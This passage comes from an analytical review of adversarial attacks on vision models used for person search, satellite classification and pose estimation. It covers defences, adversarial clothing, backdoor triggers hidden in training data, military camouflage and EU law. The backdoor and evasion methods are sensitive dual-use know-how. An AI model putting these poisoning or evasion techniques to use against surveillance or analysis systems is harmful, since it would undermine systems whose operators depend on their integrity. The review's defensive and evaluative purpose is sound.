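The full defence beats plain adversarial training in every row, but plain adversarial training with 32 images per batch slightly beats the full defence at its standard setting of 64. Zhou and colleagues report the best of three runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. The full defence also takes much longer to train. One pass through Market-1501 took 21 seconds with ordinary training, 329 with plain adversarial training and 546 with the full defence. Over 120 passes that is about 41 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours, though Zhou and colleagues call the last two comparable.

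### New cameras and stronger attackers

Market-1501 is a favourable case for the defences. The next table gives rank-1 accuracy for ResNet-50 models on other data, again at ε = 8 under the furthest-negative attack.

| Trained on | Searched | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 92.0% | 88.2% | 55.2% | 63% |
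| DukeMTMC | DukeMTMC | 83.8% | 75.8% | 43.5% | 57% |
| MSMT17 | MSMT17 | 76.6% | 49.8% | 26.7% | 54% |
| CUHK03 | CUHK03 | 44.4% | 21.6% | 4.0% | 19% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | 53.5% | 50.1% | 21.9% | 44% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 27.7% | 34.7% | 12.9% | 37% |

Every row tests the defence on new people, so new faces and clothes alone don't destroy the protection. New cameras weaken it much more. On MSMT17, the largest of these data sets, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 27 points, which few operators of a search system would accept. On the small CUHK03 set, it halves clean accuracy and still hardly works.

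Zhou and colleagues tested this defence with three existing attacks of 16 steps each. All three followed the gradients of the defended network, which is a fair start because the defence adds nothing at search time that an attacker would have to get around. They did not design an attack against the defence's particular features or report one with many more steps. In the 2019 pose tests, extra steps destroyed most of the performance that remained after a ten-step attack. The attacks also altered only the probes, so the effect of altering the gallery is unknown. The 55.2% is best read as an upper limit on the performance the model keeps under attack.

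The defence is far stronger against an attacker without access to the protected model. Noise computed on six undefended models left the protected ResNet-50 with a rank-1 accuracy of 84 to 87%, against 88.2% on clean images. Plain adversarial training did almost as well, with 83 to 86%. But an attacker could adversarially train a substitute model, which this test did not cover. Including such a model in the design made a large difference in the clothing tests described below.

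### Satellite classifiers

Satellite scene classification avoids both of these problems, since the class layer stays in use after training and the classes are usually the same in training and testing. Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) were the first to try adversarial training on it. This made their networks much more resistant, but they tested only against FGSM, and in Mei and colleagues' comparison even undefended classifiers often withstood FGSM at a small budget. A network can also learn a loss surface on which a single gradient step points the wrong way, which protects it from FGSM but not from an attack that recalculates the gradient.

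Adversarial training also needs many labelled images, and satellite collections have few. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* that networks overfit to these small collections and may become easier to attack as a result. They present a training framework for scene classification meant to address this problem. Other researchers have added unlabelled satellite images to the training.

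A general defence can work better than one designed for satellite data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that standard adversarial training on hyperspectral images resisted 50-step PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack better than a remote sensing version did. It also reports that some classes stayed much more vulnerable than others. An average across classes can hide this, and someone who wants to conceal one kind of crop or material needs only that class to be weak.

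Some defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. Researchers have trained denoising networks for this and tested them on UAE-RS, a public set of altered satellite images. Xu and Ghamisi made those images before the denoisers existed, so the noise was not designed to defeat them. An attacker who knows about a denoiser can treat it as the first layers of the model and compute the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier.

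*Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) describes robust scene classification as still an open problem and calls for better adversarial training and for certified defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated size limit can alter the output, so even a stronger attack would fail if it stayed within that limit.

### Recognising a manipulated satellite image

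A system could also refuse to classify tampered images. Attacked images tend to be assigned to particular classes, a pattern called attack selectivity, so Chen and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each class and treated unusual confidence as a sign of tampering. An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep adjusting an image until the classifier's confidence looks normal.

The broadest recent test comes from *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. Zaveri and Maiya trained 20 network designs to tell authentic satellite images from ones altered with generative models, faint pixel noise or adversarial patches. The designs included ordinary vision networks, models pretrained on Earth observation data and vision-language models.

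Patches and generated content were usually easy to separate from the rest, as long as the test images came from the same source as the training images. Most of the confusion was between authentic images and those with faint noise. This is a serious weakness in a detector, because FGSM, PGD and most of the transfer attacks produce faint noise. The confusion is unsurprising, since real images contain sensor noise and compression marks of a similar size.

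The detectors generalised poorly to variants of the manipulations absent from their training data and to images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable screening in practice. Their benchmark also has balanced classes, whereas manipulated images are presumably rare in a real archive. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 images are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the authentic ones. It would flag 9 manipulated images and about 1,000 authentic ones, so an analyst would check over 100 false alarms for each manipulated image found.

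### Pose: resisting blur is not resisting an attacker

AdvMix, the training method of Wang et al., has "adversarial" in its name but protects pose estimators from bad images. For each training image, it makes two altered copies, one with a grid of blocks removed and one with randomly chosen standard changes such as rotation. A generator network then decides, pixel by pixel, how to mix the original *I* with the two copies:

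$$I_{\text{mix}}=M_0\odot I+M_1\odot O_1(I)+M_2\odot O_2(I)$$

The weights *M* add up to 1 at every pixel. If a pixel has the value 100 in the original, 0 in the first copy and 140 in the second, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give it a value of 62. The generator learns to produce mixtures that raise the pose estimator's error, and the pose estimator learns to predict poses accurately from them. A frozen copy of the pose estimator, trained on clean images, supplies target heatmaps to preserve accuracy on such images.

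Wang et al. tested AdvMix by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to standard pose data sets. Without AdvMix, a ResNet-50 pose estimator's average precision on COCO fell from 70.4 on clean images to a mean of 47.8 on corrupted ones. Motion blur and zoom blur did the most harm, while changes in brightness and weather did less. For a bottom-up model, AdvMix raised the mean score on corrupted images from 39.9 to 45.4. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same or rose slightly, whereas adversarial training in re-identification lowered it.

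A corruption score is an average over noise that ignores the model, while an attacker picks the noise that hurts this model most. The linear approximation behind FGSM shows how different these can be. If noise adds or subtracts ε at random for each of *n* pixel values, most of its effects on the loss cancel out. If an attack chooses the signs, they all add up:

$$\text{random: about }\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}\qquad\qquad\text{attack: }\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|g_i|$$

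If the gradient is equally large for every input value, an attack has √*n* times the effect of random noise of the same size, where *n* is the number of values. A colour image of 256 by 192 pixels has 147,456 values, so the factor is 384. The gap is smaller in practice because gradients are uneven and networks are nonlinear, but a model can still become very tolerant of random noise while having little protection from an attack.

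The gap shows up even with an attack that uses no gradients. These are the pose scores from Mroczek and Kepski's comparison with random noise:

| Pose estimator | OKS, clean | Random noise | OKS Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.605 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.544 |

The attack does three times as much damage as random noise to the first model and five times as much to the second.

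Design choices that help against corruption may not help against attacks. Wang et al. found that larger backbones were more robust to corruption. Mei et al. found the same for satellite classifiers under natural noise, but size made no difference under white-box attacks. The benchmark *PoseBench* (2024) examines how backbone size, pretraining, resolution and data augmentation affect pose models under corruption, so its recommendations may not hold under attack either.

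Adversarial training of pose estimators seems to be missing from the research of 2025 and 2026, although nothing in the method rules it out. The heatmap error can serve as the loss *L*, and the model predicts the same joints in training and in use. Any such defence would need testing against more than one-step attacks. The undefended pose models that Shah and colleagues tested withstood a single gradient step fairly well, so a defence tested only with one-step attacks could look successful without having any effect.

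### One set of clothes against nine defences

Many defences against patches assume that a patch is a small, odd-looking area that software can find and remove, but adversarial clothing does not fit that description. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested nine defences on the person detector Faster R-CNN. Two people wore printed shirts and trousers and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector predicted no person box that had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped enough with the true box.

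The researchers made one set of clothes against the undefended detector and another against the adversarially trained one. They computed a third, the combined set, against both of those detectors and one protected by FNC together. The table gives the share of frames in which each set succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for the adversarially trained detector | Combined clothes |
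|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint noise, ε = 4 | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Masks areas of dense, abrupt detail | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| LGS | Suppresses abrupt changes | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Finds and repaints areas of dense detail | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
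| APE | Clips unusual features in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| FNC | Limits the strength of internal features | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Locates patches with a detector | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training did remarkably well against clothes designed to fool a different detector, for a method that used only faint noise and no patches or clothing. It lost its advantage when the clothes were designed to fool the adversarially trained detector itself. The combined clothes defeated all nine defences, although they were designed using only two of them.

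SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence, so they apparently never detected anything to remove. Both are meant to detect patches, and a pattern that covers the whole outfit has no patch-shaped outline. In the digital tests, however, SAC made detection worse, lowering the detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5 for people in harmless random patterns. Van Etten's near-perfect detection of patches in satellite images may depend just as much on the patches looking like the training examples.

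The FNC defence kept the detector's average precision above 53 against an ordinary square patch, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. When the researchers made the sides of the patch 1.5 times as long and computed it against FNC, the protected detector did no better than the undefended one.

Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so each probably comes from only 128 frames of the same two people. That is enough to show that the defences can fail badly, but not to rank those with similar rates. Success also varied a good deal with the viewing angle. The combined clothes succeeded in more than 80% of front views against every defence, and did worst from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.

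### Checks over time, sensors and people

Scoring each frame separately favours the attacker, because a surveillance system can combine frames. The adversarially trained detector still found a person in 45 of the 128 frames with the combined clothes, and the detector with FNC in only 2. A system that needs just one detection per turn would have caught at least one of the two wearers with either detector, and probably both with the adversarially trained one.

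Full clips give a better measurement than single frames. In the clothing study by Zhou, Chan and colleagues, counting a person as detected if the model found them in any frame of a clip cut the attacker's success from 86.2% of frames to 39.6% of clips, without any change to the model. But this rule also accepts every false detection. If a detector wrongly reports a person in 0.1% of the frames of an empty scene, and the errors are independent, about 16% of 180-frame clips would contain a false alarm. Attackers have also started to adapt to such checks, as the garments in *AdvSerial* are designed to make the detector miss the wearer in many consecutive frames.

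Satellite operators can compare images from different passes over the same site, since an attack may work on only one of them, as happened with the helipad in the tests by Czaja and colleagues. A label that changes while the ground looks the same would be a useful warning, but clouds, shadows and seasons also change labels, and the more often they do, the less useful the check is.

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't fool both. The 2026 clothing that evaded combined visible and thermal detectors shows that two cameras with the same view aren't enough. Optical and radar satellites should be harder to fool together, because a thin printed pattern would hardly change a vehicle's radar echo. The aerial patch studies described earlier used only optical images, so they don't show how large this benefit is.

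Human reviewers can catch an attack only in the images they see, and software that misses a patched aircraft may never pass its image on to them. If they also check a random 2% of the rejected images, each image of a hidden aircraft has a 2% chance of reaching a reviewer. Faint noise is hard to see even in the images they check, as Shah and colleagues' viewer test showed.

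## What threatens systems in use

Most of the defences above protect a trained model from altered images. A working system also has cameras, networks, archives, training data and software from outside suppliers, and an attacker can attack the system through any of them. The attacker will probably choose the easiest route, which may not require gradients.

### Who uses these models

Satellite analysis has the clearest military uses. The *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, run by the research group geoLab at the College of William & Mary in the United States, describes models trained on satellite images as a critical part of national security because they track the movement of strategic assets. Satellite images are also commonly used to check compliance with arms control agreements, and *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) reports growing interest in using AI for that work. *The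 emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites a Janes study of a nuclear site under construction in Iran and a project that counted destroyed villages in Darfur.

Companies sell person search as part of video surveillance. Avigilon's Appearance Search scans recordings from many cameras for a chosen person. Veritone sells US police departments Track, which follows people by build, hair, clothing and bags instead of the face.

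Pose estimation has more varied users. At the 2022 football World Cup, FIFA's offside system tracked up to 29 points on each player's body, 50 times a second. AltumView sells a fall detector for care homes that sends stick figures instead of video, and TuMeke estimates the strain of lifting and bending from videos of people at work. Driver monitoring mostly tracks the eyes and head, so attacks on body-joint tracking have little bearing on it.

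Attackers' motives differ across the three applications. A state has good reason to hide an aircraft from satellite image analysis, and a burglar has good reason to avoid a match in a re-identification system. In pose estimation, hardly anyone gains from making a fall detector miss a fall, but an employer might want a lifting task to look safer than it is, and the employer also controls the camera.

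### Where an attacker could get in

| Point of entry | Satellite analysis | Person search | Pose estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Covers, paint or patches on or near the object | Clothing, bags, umbrellas | Clothing, nearby objects, altered movements |
| Sensor | Radio interference with a radar satellite | A covered or dazzled lens | A covered or dazzled lens |
| Image file | Ground station, supplier or archive | Video recorder or stored gallery | Video stream between camera and model |
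| Training data | Public or purchased scenes and their labels | Labelled pictures of pedestrians | Photographs with marked joints |
| Model supply | A public pretrained network | A public pretrained network | A public pretrained network |

An outsider can nearly always reach the physical scene, but has the least control there. An attacker who alters the image file has almost complete control of the pixels, but must first break into the system or work for one of its suppliers. A digital signature added when the image is recorded would expose any later change to the file, however faint. This is more dependable than looking for adversarial noise, which *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* found hard to distinguish from authentic imagery. A signature doesn't help against a patch on a roof, because the patch was already there when the image was recorded.

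He lists four threats to satellite analysis: poisoned training data, evasion, data inference and model extraction. The last two can help an attacker prepare another attack or do harm on their own. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model often enough to train a copy, then uses the copy in place of the original to compute adversarial noise. Data inference reveals what the training set contained. That alone could be valuable in arms control, because a government that learns an inspector's model was trained on pictures of a particular site also learns that the inspector knows about the site.

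Many people can contribute to one model. In *Deep Learning from Space*, Brewer (2022) trained networks to judge road quality from overhead images. The labels came from thirty people who drove around Virginia with a phone app that measured vibration, and whose own judgements of the road determined the label thresholds. The images came from a state mapping programme and the starting weights from public networks. Only 712 of the 53,686 images showed low-quality roads, so somebody who altered 200 of those 712 would have corrupted more than a quarter of that class.

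### A hidden rule in a satellite classifier

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels. The network learns the normal task from the remaining images, but it also learns to associate the trigger with the changed labels. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this, because none of the test images contains the trigger.

Brewer and two co-authors published the first study of such attacks on satellite classifiers in 2022. The study also forms a chapter of the dissertation, which tests the attack on the UC Merced scenes and on the road images. Brewer found that the attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the classes involved. An average would hide this range, and an attacker who wants the classifier to mistake one particular class for another may find that the attack always works or never does. Two existing defences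 based on the network's internal activity were generally ineffective.

The trigger was a white square of 25 by 25 pixels. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, object that a person checking the data would easily notice it, and hide their own trigger in the coarse structure of the image. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a small, blurred version and the fine details that were removed to make it. The attack blends the blurred version *x*ₐ with that of a trigger image, *t*ₐ,

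$$x'_a=(1-\alpha)\,x_a+\alpha\,t_a$$

and then puts the picture's own details back. Dräger and colleagues set α = 0.4.

The simplest kind of wavelet represents two neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 120 by their average, 110, and their distance from it, 10. If the trigger's average there is 60, the blended average is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 60 = 90, and the pixels become 80 and 100. Both are 20 grey levels darker, far more than most attacks with a fixed budget allow, but the edge between them is as sharp as before, so the change is hard to notice without the original.

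For the trigger image, Dräger and colleagues used the Mixup blur and the Mixcut strips from Xu and Ghamisi's attack on unknown models. They altered 30% of the training images and changed each altered image's label to the next class on the list, or to the first class if it was the last. The table compares the share of altered test images that the network misclassified with the Mixcut trigger and with the white square, which they tested themselves, also at 30%.

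| Network | UC Merced, white square | UC Merced, Mixcut | AID, white square | AID, Mixcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.3% | 92.2% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 45.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.4% | 87.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 45.2% | 88.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

The plain square works about as well as the hidden trigger on AID but less well on UC Merced, where it also lowers accuracy on clean images by 4 to 14 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 for Mixcut. This may be partly due to the amount of data, since 30% of the training set is 1,500 images for AID and only 315 for UC Merced.

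The success rate counts any wrong class, not just the one the attacker chose. Some errors may therefore come from the blending itself, which replaces 40% of the image's coarse structure. The main tables don't show how often an unpoisoned network misclassifies the same altered images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The hidden trigger made a much larger difference in segmentation. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, the segmentation network PSPNet misclassified 15.5% of pixels when the trigger was a white square, which may be little more than its normal error rate. The Mixup trigger raised the figure to 85.3%, while the network's F1 score on clean images fell only from 83.1 to 82.3. The Mixup trigger changes the image's coarse structure and so affects every pixel, whereas a small square can't easily influence pixels far from it.

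A hidden trigger doesn't hide a wrong label. If the classes are numbered alphabetically, the altered UC Merced images include aeroplanes labelled as baseball diamonds. When 30% of labels are wrong, someone who checks ten random images will find at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%$$

The attack is more plausible when the attacker supplies a finished model, because the buyer never sees the training labels. Dräger and colleagues mention that an attacker could use either third-party data or ready-trained models.

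The two triggers also need different access once the model is in use. An attacker needs the image file to blend in coarse structure. The white square is easier to spot in the training data, but an attacker could lay it on the ground, although neither study tested this. A UC Merced pixel covers 30 centimetres, so the square would be 7.5 metres wide, about the size of a large tarpaulin.

### A trigger for people the model has never met

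A re-identification model can't learn a rule such as "call this person number 12", because the people in the search are not among its training classes. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, get round this by computing the trigger from a picture of whoever the attacker wants to impersonate:

1. A network turns a reference picture of the target person into a code of 128 bits.
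2. A second network hides the code in another person's picture as faint noise over the whole image.
3. The attacker labels the altered picture as the target person and adds it to the training data.

A model trained on many such pairs learns to recognize people by the hidden code instead of the body. At search time, the attacker can make a code for someone new.

Sun and colleagues altered about 37.5% of the training images. The next table shows the rank-10 accuracy of three systems based on ResNet-50, which is the share of searches that returned the right person among the first ten results. The last column shows the share that returned the target person among the first ten.

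| System | Data set | Poisoned model, clean image | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastReID | Market-1501 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 1.1% | 98.0% |
| BoT | Market-1501 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| MGN | Market-1501 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FastReID | DukeMTMC | 96.1% | 89.0% | 0.3% | 92.8% |
| BoT | DukeMTMC | 95.5% | 87.3% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
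| MGN | DukeMTMC | 93.1% | 83.1% | 0.5% | 86.3% |

The column for clean models gives a comparison that the satellite tables lack. The hidden noise barely affects clean models on Market-1501 and lowers their scores by roughly 8 to 11 points on DukeMTMC, so nearly all the damage comes from the planted rule.

The code has to contain information about the target. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with random noise, impersonation succeeded in only 1.3% of cases at a poisoning rate of 39%.

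These rates understate how hard impersonation is to carry out. The paper defines success with the trigger on both the probe and the gallery images, so an attacker would also have to alter stored pictures. Evasion needs the trigger only on the probe. Several systems also have the same impersonation rate, 99.91% on Market-1501 and 93.36% on DukeMTMC, perhaps because the same searches fail on each system for a reason unrelated to the model.

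The attack got past three defences. A detector for poisoned images, trained only on clean data, passed 98.7% of the altered Market-1501 images as clean. Removing neurons that the trigger activates lowered normal accuracy about as fast as it lowered the attack's success. Repainting the part of the image that most influenced the result left the attack's success rate at 93.75%, because the noise covers the whole image.

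None of these defences checks the labels, which are again the attack's weak point. More than a third of the images are under the wrong person's name, so a quick look through the folders would turn up people whose clothes don't match the other images. Because the trigger is faint noise, nobody can wear it, and the attacker needs access both during training and during the search.

### Tyres on bombers

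In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres covering its wings and part of its fuselage. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from blasts, but The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* noted that they had not appeared during Ukraine's many earlier drone attacks on the base. They appeared around the time Ukraine first used a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which reportedly has an infrared camera in its nose.

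Such a missile can compare its camera's image with stored pictures of the target. Tyres could disturb the comparison by breaking up the aircraft's infrared outline, as The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* explains. A simplified stored picture might have the value +1 for aircraft and −1 for tarmac, with equal areas of each. If tyres make a share *q* of the aircraft look like tarmac, the correlation between the two images falls from 1 to

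$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q}}$$

Covering 30% of the aircraft gives a correlation of 0.73, and covering 60% gives 0.50. If the missile requires a correlation of 0.7, the crew has to cover somewhat more than a third of the aircraft. They don't need to know anything else about the software.

The best-known evidence for this explanation is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion in 2024. She said that with tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. But Moore was talking about AI-driven targeting in general and called tyres a classic unclassified example. According to Business Insider, she did not specifically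 mention the Russian examples.

Her remark is therefore good evidence that an official who works with vision models thinks tyres can confuse them. It is weaker evidence of what Russian commanders intended, and no evidence that a missile missed because of tyres. She may also have been describing a different kind of software from the missiles', because an older image-matching missile can work without a neural network.

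Russia has tried other disguises too:

| Measure | Likely purpose | What the reports establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers and a Su-34 | Break up the outline or infrared signature | The tyres were there |
| Outlines of Tu-95 bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 | Draw missiles away from real aircraft | The outlines were there, one of them near a real bomber |
| Outline of a submarine with a false tower at a naval base | Same | At least one example |
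| Dark infrared-suppressing paint on large parts of warships | Change the ship's outline for image-matching missiles | The paint appeared around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles |

(The purposes are The War Zone's interpretation.)

Radar satellites have a different weakness. A strong transmitter on the same frequency can drown out the echoes of their pulses and leave bright streaks across the image. Two reports from November 2023 cover interference over Crimea, a Universe Space Tech article by Burlaka and H. I. Sutton's Naval News report "Russia's powerful invisible defenses around Sevastopol rendered visible". As Sutton's title suggests, a powerful transmitter gives away its own position, which is a drawback for anyone using it to hide. An air-defence radar can also cause interference during normal operation, without targeting a satellite.

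### Ordinary deception or an adversarial attack?

None of these accounts describes a pattern computed to fool a model. Tyres and paint exploit the same features that people use to recognise an aircraft, so they would also have made sense against a human observer in 1940. An adversarial patch uses features that affect the network's output but mean little to a person.

Distinguishing an adversarial pattern from ordinary camouflage would require comparing its effect with that of an ordinary pattern of the same size. In Adhikari and colleagues' digital tests, a large patch of random noise did about half as much damage to detection as the optimised pattern. Covering equipment with old tyres might achieve a similar effect at almost no cost. Achieving the full effect requires a substitute model, a printer and some confidence that the pattern will also work against the enemy's software.

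Field reports are a poor guide to how often optimised attacks occur, because a successful attack causes a missed detection that looks like any other, and a military that discovered the cause would have good reason not to disclose it. In person search, the closest any study above came to attacking a system in use was Wang and colleagues' trial on Baidu's attribute service. The pose estimation attacks used research data.

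### How much cheap evasion matters

Moore was concerned about how long a defender takes to respond. If users take six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the day after they finish. She proposed letting users near the front label new images and retrain the model themselves. This would shorten the delay, but it would also allow more people to add bad training data, so He's call for access and quality control of data and models would matter more.

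The best argument that evasion already matters is that even an unsophisticated attacker who succeeds only some of the time can make an operator distrust the software. The operator then has to send people back to the images, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

The argument works for tyres, though, and is no reason for an attacker to prefer an adversarial pattern. A plain cover is often better. The War Zone quotes a Russian Telegram channel, Fighterbomber, which responded to the tyres by calling for light shelters or canopies over combat-ready aircraft. A canopy hides the type of aircraft, and whether one is there at all, from both software and human analysts. It also works from every overhead angle and against models that don't exist yet. Van Etten found that a patch can reveal the object it is meant to hide.

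Similar shortcuts exist in the other two tasks. In standard re-identification data, people wear the same clothes at every camera, so a person who changes his coat between two cameras removes much of what the model relies on. This takes less preparation than the attack in *advPattern*, where the attacker first photographs himself from the surveillance cameras' positions. Stepping behind a piece of furniture is usually enough to defeat a pose estimator.

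Simple methods also have limits. A canopy shows an analyst where to look, and an aircraft under one can't take off. A decoy has to keep fooling observers over time. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that decoys would have to imitate a base's daily activity and the signals that real aircraft produce. Van Etten suggests that future work could try a simple pattern in an empty field that would make a model detect a full car park. The pattern could cause a false alarm without looking like cars, but a person who opened the image would immediately see that the field was empty.

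Optimised attacks have a clear advantage mainly where the attacker can edit the image file or supply the model, because the change can then be precise, repeatable and hard to see. On the ground, an adversarial pattern is worth using only if the object has to stay in the open, an ordinary cover would attract attention, and software alone decides whether a person looks at the image.

### Evasion as a form of privacy

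Some people who want to avoid a camera network have done nothing wrong. A demonstrator, a journalist's source or a woman hiding from a violent partner may have better reasons for escaping a person search than the operator has for running it. The Italian fashion label Cap_able sells knitwear with patterns meant to confuse person detectors.

Someone seeking privacy would use the same technology as a burglar but has a harder task. A burglar may need to escape only one search, on one evening, and can choose his route. Someone seeking privacy needs protection every day, from cameras and models she knows nothing about. Even Zhou and colleagues' outfit would be poor protection for somebody walking through a city, because the detector spotted its wearers at least once in most three-second clips.

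A garment that defeats today's re-identification model may fail against next year's, and the operator can run the new model on stored video. A distinctive pattern may also make the wearer easier for a guard to remember, and if few people wear it, the operator can search for the pattern to find her.

The case for altering image files is stronger than the case for wearing adversarial clothing. People who publish photographs can add noise to them before they enter someone else's database, without printing anything. However, the noise may not work against later models, and it can't be added this way to pictures taken by surveillance cameras. Limits on what camera operators may record, keep and search protect everyone in view, including people who don't know about adversarial clothing.

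### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act limits some uses of person search. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. The Act allows searches of recorded footage under certain conditions and classes remote biometric identification systems as high-risk.

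This may not cover every re-identification system. The Act defines biometric data by a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Build and gait fit that definition and clothing does not, but an embedding mixes all three. A search may also link two pictures of a stranger without establishing who she is. A supplier could argue that a system based on clothing falls outside the rules, and a regulator or court would probably have to settle the question.

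Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must address poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples, which covers most of the points of entry described above. The article sets no perturbation budget, success rate or test method. Unless technical standards require more, a supplier could meet a loose reading of it with a defence tested only against one-step noise.

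These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, including remote biometric identification and monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A pose estimator could fall under either date, or neither, depending on the purpose it is sold for.

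The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include the satellite models with the most determined attackers. Many civil land-cover classifiers are not on the Act's high-risk list. Article 15 therefore has little effect on satellite analysis.

The Act places duties on those who supply and operate AI systems, and it does not forbid anyone to wear a confusing pattern. But Article 15 makes no exception for people who evade a system to protect their privacy, so the supplier of a high-risk person search system has to guard against the patterns they wear just as it does against those worn by burglars.
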